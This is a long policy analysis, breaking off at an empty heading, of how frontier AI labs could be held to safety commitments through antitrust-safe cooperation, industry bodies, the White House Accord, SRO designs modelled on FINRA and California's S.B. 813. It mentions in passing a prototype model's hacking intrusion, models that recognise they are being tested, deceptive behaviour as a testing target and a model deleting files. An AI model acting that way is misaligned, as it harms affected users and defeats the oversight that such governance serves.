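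Suppose a strict statute would cost Tarnfield $3 billion, and a public breach of its pledge would make the statute 15 percentage points more likely. The expected cost of the breach is $450 million, equal to the gain from skipping the test. Now suppose the lab and its pledge stay the same, but legislators lose interest, so the breach makes the statute only 2 points more likely. The expected cost falls to $60 million, and skipping the test is profitable again.

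The threat of a statute is poorly targeted, because the statute would burden every lab while the one that cheated kept its gain. The other labs have a reason to press it to comply, but each would prefer that someone else did it.

The threat of regulation also gives a lab no reason to keep a commitment if the lab wants to be regulated. Anthropic gave an "anti-regulatory political climate" as one of its reasons for rewriting its policy, and noted that safety had gained little traction at the federal level. It had hoped that crossing its thresholds would help persuade governments to bind its competitors too, and by February 2026 that looked unlikely. This seems to be what it meant, rather than that it had stopped fearing regulation. Williams and Freund reply that a company which blames a collective action problem should, by its own logic, be pushing harder for regulation.

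The Future of Life Institute found that four leading labs had weakened or voided their pause pledges by July 2026. This is equally consistent with a fading threat and with growing rivalry, which are hard to separate because they came at the same time.

The threat of new laws partly returned after the Hugging Face incident. On 18 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave an expert group two months to recommend ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. The federal threat was weaker, since President Trump dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax" at the UN, as Fladgate records. Also in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. They may have feared new laws, or the incidents may have alarmed them. A better test will be whether the labs keep their new precautions once public attention moves on.

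### What antitrust law lets labs agree

Labs that want an explicit agreement, rather than just hoping others will reciprocate, have to consider antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. For most kinds of co-operation, courts apply a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* sets out roughly how far labs can cooperate under antitrust law. They can probably share technical details of threats and weaknesses, report incidents to each other and test models jointly. The federal antitrust agencies accepted similar exchanges about cyber-attacks in a 2014 statement. Agreements about release dates, investment in training or the pace of development are much riskier, because they limit what competitors produce. Labs that agree to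 slow down together could look like a cartel, although each may slow down on its own.

For the second calculation, the law tolerates co-operation that improves monitoring, but an agreement to stop one lab from gaining when another waits could be illegal.

In September 2026, Amodei requested a waiver only for "certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would permit a co-ordinated slowdown. Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chairman, argued that regulation would raise barriers to new competitors and that an exemption would then let the incumbents protected by those barriers co-operate. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was giving his personal opinion.

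OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company, Anthropic and Google could talk about safety without a waiver and had already been working together on it for several weeks. Lehane and Amodei may disagree less than it seems, because Lehane was defending conversations about safety, which the law probably allows, while Amodei also wanted rivals to co-ordinate a slower pace, which it may not allow.

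Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under a waiver. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he also speaks for the kind of company such an agreement could shut out.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts it consulted opposed an exemption, though many welcomed guidance from the agencies. It quotes them anonymously and gives no tally, so it is more useful for their arguments than as a measure of opinion. One respondent cited a Supreme Court case about the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering endangers the public. In 1978 the Court refused to accept safety as a defence. Courts could also reject that defence from labs that agreed to delay their models.

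Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that legal risk can still discourage co-operation that a court would eventually allow. On 18 September, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google of agreeing to slow development. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the complaint relies on Amodei's public call for co-ordinated pacing and on rival executives' public endorsements of it. The claim is unproven, but if courts accept that reasoning, even a published promise to pause if others pause might become risky, which is the most natural way for rivals to co-operate without a contract.

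Guidance would offer only partial protection. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had published no replacement by mid-2026, according to *The "Safety" Cartel* (aicentral). A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. But the letter doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, and the department can change its mind. Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, note that the department relaunched the programme on 8 July 2026 and four weeks later withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987.

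A law requiring every lab to run the same test would avoid much of this difficulty, because a lab that delayed a release to comply with it would not be making an agreement with its rivals.

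## Leaving the standards to the industry

Even if no law requires a common test, labs can agree on one within the limits of antitrust law. An industry body usually starts by comparing how its members already test their models, then publishes the practices they share for others to follow. Deciding what to do about a member that ignores those practices is harder.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in July 2023. In their joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to work on technical evaluations and a public library of solutions to support industry standards. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, when the Forum called itself the only industry-supported body dedicated to the safety of frontier models. Technology companies have since launched at least one other industry group, the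 Open Secure AI Alliance, as SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* reported in July 2026.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists the criteria for joining. A company must have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must also publicly acknowledge that such models carry risks, publish guidelines for handling them, support outside research and evaluation, and help fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years. The most demanding criterion is evidence of safety reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment", which a lab can meet without ever having delayed a deployment.

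These criteria are all tests for admission and provide for no later inspection or penalty, so a member whose practices slip has little to fear from the Forum. The Forum's membership page named six companies in 2025, but by August 2026 the home page showed only the four founders, and it is unclear whether Amazon and Meta have left.

The Frontier Model Forum's main products are technical reports. One describes how companies carry out "frontier capability assessments", which test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or mount a serious cyber-attack. The Forum presents the report as a snapshot of emerging industry practice. The report is useful to a newer lab that wants to copy a method, but a description of what members already do can't easily serve as a stricter standard for them.

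A formal standard may come next. In June 2026 the US standards committee INCITS invited industry, government, academics and civil society to help write a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the project in ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). ANSI accredits American standards developers and requires them to consider objections and offer an appeal, so outside groups have firmer procedural rights here than at the Forum. But reaching consensus takes time, so the process suits settled practices better than the newest tests. Labs can also ignore the finished standard unless a law or a customer's contract requires it.

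### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want something stronger. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of what is publicly known about the body, including its name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, comes from unnamed people who spoke to the technology news site The Information for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The companies modelled it on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Unlike FINRA, the Authority would not answer to a government agency.

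Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that the Authority would write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and support outside organisations that test models before release. It would also define what labs' existing voluntary commitments mean in practice, which could matter most because so many of them are too vague to score. For example, if the Authority ruled that "external testing" meant at least two weeks' access with product filters off, a lab that allowed three days could no longer claim to have complied.

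The working group has not settled whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing. Some members think CAISI has too few resources and want the Authority to run additional evaluations.

The names under discussion suggest that the founders want credibility with both parties. For chief executive, they considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Some of these people had not been formally approached.

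Barnes and Christiano know the subject as well as anyone, but their other roles show how hard it is to staff such a body with people who have no stake in it. Barnes founded METR, which evaluates frontier models, and would be advising on the qualifications its competitors need. Christiano would be advising on standards for a company whose foundation's board he sits on. Recusal rules could deal with much of this, but the body's founders have not published any.

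The founders originally wanted federal oversight. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, the White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. The effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed it. Stan adds that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Officials then told the three labs to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved. That condition gave a veto to any large company that opposed a regulator, including Meta and Nvidia.

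By early December 2026 the Authority still seemed to be a plan. The founders had hoped to open it by the end of the year or early in 2027. One unreliable report says that it has launched, but the three companies do not appear to have announced anything.

### The White House Accord

The White House instead got a one-page pledge, written largely by Zuckerberg, one of the opponents. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, repeats reports by Semafor and Politico that the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg circulated a draft and Huang gathered support. On 29 September President Trump signed it with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended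 the lunch where the executives agreed the text, but neither company signed.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks each company for four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
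2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

The first layer has one advantage over many laws: it covers training, so it applies even to models that a lab never releases. Its wording on hacking seems to address the Hugging Face incident directly.

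Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, and leaves the companies to meet regularly and work out standards. The accord contains no penalties, timeline or duty to publish, although officials and signatories have since been working towards first deadlines at the end of 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary.

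Suppose Tarnfield, the invented lab from the earlier examples, signed the Accord. It chooses its own auditor and allows four days for the audit. The auditor finds that the system monitoring Tarnfield's training runs was switched off for six weeks. The board committee reads the report and asks management to fix the problem, and management turns the system back on. Tarnfield has arguably complied with every layer. Nobody outside the company knows about the six weeks, and an outside group that suspected something would have no procedure for finding out.

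The signatories accept that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was a start and something the whole industry could agree to. Agreements with such broad support are usually less precise. The two companies most sceptical of a regulator signed alongside the three that had asked for one, presumably because the Accord required little that any of them objected to.

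### Whether a broken promise counts as deception

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It might also have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their decisions. A public promise that a company doesn't keep can meet that test, even if the promise was voluntary.

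The commission has applied this to an industry code before. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million over its tracking of people who used Apple's Safari browser. The commission alleged, among other things, that Google had misrepresented its compliance with the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, a self-regulatory body for online advertisers.

A case under the Accord would be easiest to bring over the third layer. If Tarnfield told customers that an independent auditor assessed its controls, and it had never hired one, the claim would be false and a business customer could well have relied on it. The signatories wrote that the controls would give customers and the public confidence, which helps show that the promise matters. A case over the first layer would be much harder, because Tarnfield promised "robust" controls and its lawyers would argue that the controls were robust and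 failed anyway.

Even if the FTC won a case, the company might not have to pay much. The commission could fine Google because the company was already under an order from an earlier case. For a first deception, it can generally obtain only an order to stop, and it can seek penalties if the company later breaks that order. Outsiders such as campaign groups can send the FTC a complaint, but the commission need not act on it or explain its decision, and the statute gives them no right to sue.

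Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's "Super Intelligence" task force, said in October that it would check how companies carry out the Accord and would work with the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. He wants to base standards for developers on existing criminal and civil law. Lawyers doubt that this will work, since legislators did not write product liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. Deception law has less of this problem, because the question is whether what the company said was true. Securities law could work similarly for investors in publicly traded signatories, which have included Anthropic since November. But a lab can protect itself under both kinds of law by promising less.

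### The Paris call

Some labs did promise more in November 2026. Six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, back the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies committed to permit some independent testing, give early warning of problems, and shut down systems that go wrong. Signatories also agreed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and risks, and to develop and follow common technical standards.

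On paper, the call goes further than the Accord, mainly because it includes disclosure. Its weakness is that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, so it leaves out an important part of the frontier. It remains open to new signatories. BetaKit adds that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

The companies that did sign have a mixed record. By mid-2026 Mistral had apparently not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, and Anthropic later withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute before release. Anthropic could probably do so again without breaking a promise of "some" testing, if another evaluator had tested the model.

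On 4 December, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published an even softer text of ten principles at an event hosted by King Charles III. Representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended. According to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, the principles require AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and humans to always be in control. Few people would disagree with these requirements, and it would be very difficult to show that a particular lab had broken them.

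Companies have signed pledges twice at the White House, and also in Seoul and Paris. All of these pledges rest on the idea that companies that commit publicly, alongside their peers, will behave better than those that don't. Researchers have tested this idea in an older industry, over a much longer period.

### The chemical industry's experience

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the disaster damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. In 1988 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to commit to its principles and to codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. Members reported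 their own progress, and the association did not in practice expel companies that fell behind.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme made members cleaner. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Because some chemicals are far more toxic than others and large plants emit more, they weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and industry.

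Members of Responsible Care improved no faster than other companies, and some estimates suggested that they improved more slowly. Because the whole industry became cleaner over the period, a trade association looking only at its own members would have seen steady progress and could have credited Responsible Care.

King and Lenox explain this by opportunism. A member benefits from the programme's good name whether or not it does the work, so without sanctions it is better off leaving the work to others. Peer pressure and shared norms were supposed to prevent this, but apparently they were not strong enough. A later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), used data up to 2001 and found that plants owned by members emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members.

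The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, changed the programme in the 2000s. It required members to have an independent auditor certify their management systems, where previously they could vouch for themselves, and it began to publish performance figures for individual companies. It is harder to say whether certification also reduced pollution. The auditor confirms that a company has procedures and follows them, but this does not establish that the company pollutes less. The data that King and Lenox used end well before the change.

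Accidents may be different. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership more than halved the likelihood of an accident at a plant. Their data run from 1988 to 2010, covering years before and after certification, so we can't attribute the whole effect to auditors. One possible explanation is that an explosion is expensive for the company and widely noticed, while slightly higher emissions cost it little and go unnoticed.

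If that is right, voluntary frontier standards should work best against failures that are visible and damaging to the lab itself, such as a model deleting a customer's files, and worst where a lab cuts corners quietly, for instance by shortening an evaluation. The chemical studies were possible because American factories had to report their emissions by law, whether or not they had joined Responsible Care. No comparable public record shows how long each lab tested each model, so a frontier AI programme could fail in the same way without anyone being able to demonstrate it.

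### Why the nuclear operators did better

American nuclear power is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's (1994) account of INPO, takes its title from the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

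INPO regularly sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant. They spend days watching people work and then give the plant an overall rating. INPO presents the ratings to the industry's chief executives in private, so the head of a badly run plant has to sit with his peers as they learn its rating. Rees thought this embarrassment was a strong motive. Companies also have a financial motive, because the industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when setting premiums.

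Peer pressure from INPO had little effect at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, until a public regulator closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered a shutdown after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board to deal with senior management's failures, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

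American reactors became more reliable in the years after INPO was founded. INPO doesn't account for all of that improvement, since the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators learned from experience. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members in the chemical industry, but that isn't possible here because every operator belongs to INPO.

The system was also closed to outsiders. Critical Mass, a Public Citizen project, used freedom of information law to seek INPO reports held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could keep them confidential because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. INPO argued that plant staff would be less candid if their words could become public. That may well be true, but the confidentiality made the best-known success of industry self-regulation rather hard for outsiders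 to contest.

Frontier AI has some of what made INPO work:

| Condition | US nuclear operators | Frontier labs in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection by peers | Regular visits by teams that include other plants' staff | OpenAI and Anthropic negotiating tests of each other's released models |
| Pressure on the chief executive | Ratings presented to all the industry's chief executives | Under the Accord, reports go only to the company's own board committee |
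| Insurance | Mutual insurer requires membership and considers ratings | Nothing comparable known |
| Shared fate | An accident at one plant threatens every plant | Partial: a scandal may bring new laws for all, but rivals can gain customers |
| A regulator behind the industry body | Can shut a plant | The EU can fine labs and restrict models; US federal powers are improvised |

Shared fate is probably the largest difference. In the 1980s most American electricity companies had a regional monopoly, and state regulators let them recover their costs from customers, so an operator in Ohio lost nothing by teaching one in Georgia how to run a reactor more safely. Labs compete for the same customers and engineers, and details of how a lab trains and tests its models may be worth a great deal to a rival. The Hugging Face incident led to calls for regulation of the whole industry, so labs do share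 a fate to some extent. But a lab that markets itself as the careful one might benefit from a competitor's accident.

The missing regulator would be easier to supply. The US government can act quickly when it wants to, as its June order to Anthropic showed. But a permanent agency with inspectors and known powers backed INPO, so an operator could predict what would happen if it ignored INPO's advice. A lab would find it much harder to predict what would happen if it ignored the planned Standards Authority, and might reasonably assume there would be no consequences.

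### What private standards are good for

Supporters of private standards can still point to some real advantages, one of which is speed. Only days separated Zuckerberg's conversation with Johnson from the signing of the Accord, while New York's law will not take effect until January 2027. If a new model learns to recognise that it is being tested, an industry body could in principle rewrite the test within weeks. But the Accord was quick partly because it left out contested issues, so it does not show how fast the labs could agree on a demanding test.

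Another reason to leave the standards to the industry is that most of the people who know how to run frontier AI evaluations work at the labs or at a few small organisations nearby. A public agency can hire some of them, but CAISI's reported lack of resources suggests that this is difficult.

Private standards can also cross borders more easily than statutes. Under the Paris call, French, Canadian and American companies commit to the same text. The EU can bind any company that sells in Europe, but most countries lack that leverage, and a lab would rather follow one set of tests than twenty. Still, a private standard's reach depends on who joins, and none of the Frontier Model Forum's members is Chinese. If Chinese labs don't follow a standard, American labs have the same excuse that Anthropic gave for dropping its pause pledge.

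The internet is a partly encouraging precedent. Volunteer engineers, many of them employed by competing companies, write its technical protocols through a body that has no power to punish anyone. Companies follow the protocols because a product that departs from them can't connect to everyone else's. Some of the Standards Authority's work would be similar, because labs benefit from a common format for incident reports or a common definition of a capability test, almost regardless of which one they choose. A private body can probably do that work well. A rule that requires labs to hold back a finished model is different, because a lab that ignores it can sell its product first, and no technical incompatibility stops it.

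Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, have a further objection. 李 reports fears in the industry that the Standards Authority could become a barrier to entry, and that open-model developers in particular could be shut out of writing the standards. Even voluntary standards could create such a barrier. If banks and governments bought only from certified labs, a developer without a certificate would lose their business.

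Cost is part of the problem. Suppose an audit and the required tests cost $3 million per model. That is 0.005% of annual revenue for Tarnfield, which takes in $60 billion a year, but 10% for a small developer that takes in $30 million. Some requirements might also be impossible for an open model to meet. A company that runs its model on its own servers can shut it down, as expected under the Paris call, but a developer that has published the weights can't recall the copies.

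A capability threshold could spare small developers most of this, and the plan seems to include one. The Authority would initially leave out Meta and many open-model developers, and would bring them in if their models became capable enough. This only partly answers the objection, because the Authority would also set the threshold, and the three founders have not said whether anyone else would get a vote. A low threshold would burden their smaller competitors, while a high one could leave a dangerous open model outside the standard until after its release, when nobody can withdraw it.

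## Supervising an industry regulator or licensing private verifiers

The planned Standards Authority would copy FINRA, the American stockbrokers' regulator, but without the government agency that oversees it. Adding such an agency would make the design a supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO). The industry pays for an SRO and writes its rules, and the agency can change or veto them. In another design, a government licenses several private firms to check the labs and lets each lab pick one. Both designs try to use the industry's knowledge without letting it make the final decisions.

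### How FINRA works

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has worked through SROs since 1934. One of them is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. Thomas, a Harvard law student who wants a similar body for AI, describes its main features:

1. Every brokerage firm has to join. A company that lists its shares can choose between stock exchanges with different rules, but a broker has only FINRA.
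2. Members pay fees, which fund a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's own.
3. The SEC sets rules for FINRA's board and currently requires a majority of directors to be independent of the industry.
4. FINRA drafts its own rules and files them with the SEC. A major change goes out for public comment and needs the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months. A minor one takes effect on publication, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it.
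5. FINRA's staff examine members and investigate suspected violations.
6. FINRA can fine a member, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently.
7. The member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

Compulsory membership secures most of the compliance, because a broker can't gain an advantage over its rivals by staying outside. Brokers can also follow common rules without breaking antitrust law, since Congress set up the arrangement.

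Outsiders have more ways to challenge decisions under this arrangement than under a purely private body. Anyone can comment on a major rule, and the SEC has to justify its approval. In 2017 a federal appeals court sent back the SEC's approval of a plan by another SRO, the Options Clearing Corporation, because the SEC had relied on the organisation's own analysis without checking it. But the challengers were trading firms and exchanges with money at stake, and a campaign group might struggle to show a court that a rule had harmed it. Someone who thinks FINRA punished a member too lightly has no comparable way to appeal.

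### The odd-eighths scandal and the Madoff fraud

American share prices used to move in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers almost never quoted odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares, and they suspected tacit collusion. If every dealer sticks to even eighths, the gap between the buying and selling price, which is the dealers' margin, can't fall below 25 cents.

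FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, owned Nasdaq and regulated the dealers who traded on it. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to police the dealers and found that they had too much influence over it. The association agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better oversight, and the SEC required a more diverse board, with seats for the public.

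The SRO was captured, and its supervisor corrected it only after two academics had found the pattern in public price data. An AI regulator's examinations would produce no such public data unless the statute required it.

Bernard Madoff's fraud is a worse failure because the SEC, which supervises FINRA, missed it too. Madoff paid existing investors with new investors' money until his arrest in December 2008. His brokerage was a FINRA member, but examiners who visited it didn't discover the fraud, partly because he ran the scheme through an investment advisory business, which was outside FINRA's authority. The SEC had authority over that business. Its inspector general later counted six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992, none of which led the SEC to uncover the scheme. FINRA responded to the fraud by setting up a whistleblower office.

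An AI regulator with authority only over released models would similarly miss prototypes like the one behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

Thomas notes that the SEC has compared self-regulatory organizations (SROs) with other designs and consistently concluded that their expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk of capture. The SEC has a stake in that conclusion, because without FINRA it would need the staff and money to examine 3,000 brokers itself.

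### The Hassabis proposal

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on FINRA for frontier AI. He offered it as a more predictable process than the government order that had led Anthropic to take two models offline a month earlier. TechCentral reports that the labs would fund the body and the US government would back it. Most board members would be independent technical experts, and the others would represent industry, government and open-source developers. The body would test models for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deceptive behaviour.

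At first, labs would voluntarily submit models "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests proved reliable, passing them could become a condition of deployment in the United States. The rules would cover any frontier model, open or closed, from any country, but exempt start-ups and academic systems.

The 30 days is a maximum if read literally, so a lab that handed over its model two days before release would have taken part. Hassabis expected prestige to draw labs in, because an invitation to be tested would show that a company matters. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, was doubtful, pointing out that comparable international bodies, such as the Basel committee on banking supervision, worked because non-compliance carried real penalties.

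The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the proposal within a day, though Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency with power to block unsafe models. The White House was less enthusiastic. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the Financial Times that there would be no "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. He was later a candidate to run the unsupervised Standards Authority.

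TechCentral raises three further problems. Hassabis did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. The plan would leave the government's export-control powers in place, so officials could still act outside the agreed process, as they did in June. Countries that use frontier models but don't build them would have no seat on the board.

### Thomas's statutory version

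Thomas would skip the voluntary stage and have Congress create a new supervising agency. Every company above certain levels of computing power, revenue and research spending would have to join a self-regulatory organisation, and the agency would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as that organisation. The Forum currently has no published procedure for inspecting or penalising its members, so this would be a large change.

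In his example, a lab whose model scores above a threshold on a test of biological risk would have to run a specified set of further tests and submit the results before release. If it released the model without finishing the tests, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the lab. The agency could go to court itself if the Forum did nothing.

The suspension would matter more than the fine to Tarnfield, the hypothetical lab that gained $450 million by skipping a two-week evaluation. Thomas would also let the Forum's test updates take effect immediately, but the agency could suspend them.

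### A dozen members instead of 3,000

Thomas expects an AI regulator to have perhaps a dozen members, which he thinks would make it easier to supervise. The supervising agency would have few rule changes to follow, and a fraudster like Madoff could not hide among thousands of firms. But Madoff was already prominent, having chaired Nasdaq, and people had complained about him by name. A small membership would help an agency that follows up complaints, but it wouldn't ensure that the agency does.

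It would also make some parts of FINRA's design harder to copy. Thomas would give every member a board seat. With 12 members, an independent majority would need at least 13 more directors, who would all have to understand frontier AI and have no ties to a lab. Giving the labs three or four seats between them would be more practical.

Permanent bars would also be a less credible threat against AI labs than against brokers. If FINRA bars a broker, the broker's customers can move to one of thousands of others. Barring one of a dozen labs could cut off many millions of users and perhaps some government departments, so officials would hesitate. They could more readily use the threat of suspending a single model.

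Tacit collusion is generally easier among a few companies than among many. Twelve labs could settle on a test that all their next models were likely to pass, and the agency might not have the expertise to notice. Thomas wants labs to lend research and safety staff to the committees that write the audit rules. That would give the regulator knowledge it can't easily hire, but it would also let the labs influence the details that determine how strict a rule is.

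Thomas worries less about established labs shutting out newcomers, arguing that anyone building a frontier model already spends billions and can afford to comply. This is probably right for the largest companies, but it is less reassuring for a developer just above the threshold, whose main protection would be the chance to object during public comment.

### Private regulators that compete

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a monopoly. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes licensing several private regulators instead. The government would set the outcomes they must achieve. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from one of them, and they would compete to find cheaper or better methods. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients fell short.

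This would suit self-driving cars fairly well. A government could set a maximum accident rate and count the accidents, without knowing much about how the software works. But a catastrophe caused by a frontier model might happen once or never, so a private regulator could have a perfect record for years whether its methods were good or poor.

Thomas similarly objects that the government's experts would have to develop and run their own tests to know whether private auditors' results were valid, which would duplicate the auditors' work. He would instead set requirements for the process, because it is easier to check whether a lab ran a test than whether the world became safer.

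Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Labs that opted in to oversight by a government-authorised private body would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models.

That protection is worth only as much as the damages a lab expects to pay. If Tarnfield expected lawsuits over misuse to cost it $40 million a year, it would accept rules that cost less than that and decline stricter ones. The incentive is weakest for catastrophes, because labs already discount damages larger than they could pay. Injured people would also lose a claim against the lab.

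### What California enacted

California's S.B. 813 began close to Ball's idea but ended up far from it, so accounts written before September 2026 describe a different law. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) contains the successive versions. An early version would have let the attorney general designate private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

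A later draft dropped the presumption and gave the work to a new state commission. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the commission would have written both a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard". The bill that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September did not include the commission either.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are AI auditors with proven expertise in assessing risk. The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove an IVO, for instance over a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result.

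Labs do not have to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A lab can show the audit to a court as evidence of care, but the audit does not give the lab immunity.

The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* accurately calls the framework voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January. Given the 2028 deadline, the first IVO may not start work for some time. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, A.B. 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

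In April, Thomas criticised the bill for giving AI companies no direct role in setting standards. The final version requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Consumer, labour and civil society groups are on a longer list of bodies that the agency consults "as appropriate", so they have no guaranteed place.

On its own, S.B. 813 gives a lab little reason to change its conduct. It may matter more if another law makes audits compulsory, because the state would already have a list of approved auditors.

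### The FRONTIER Act

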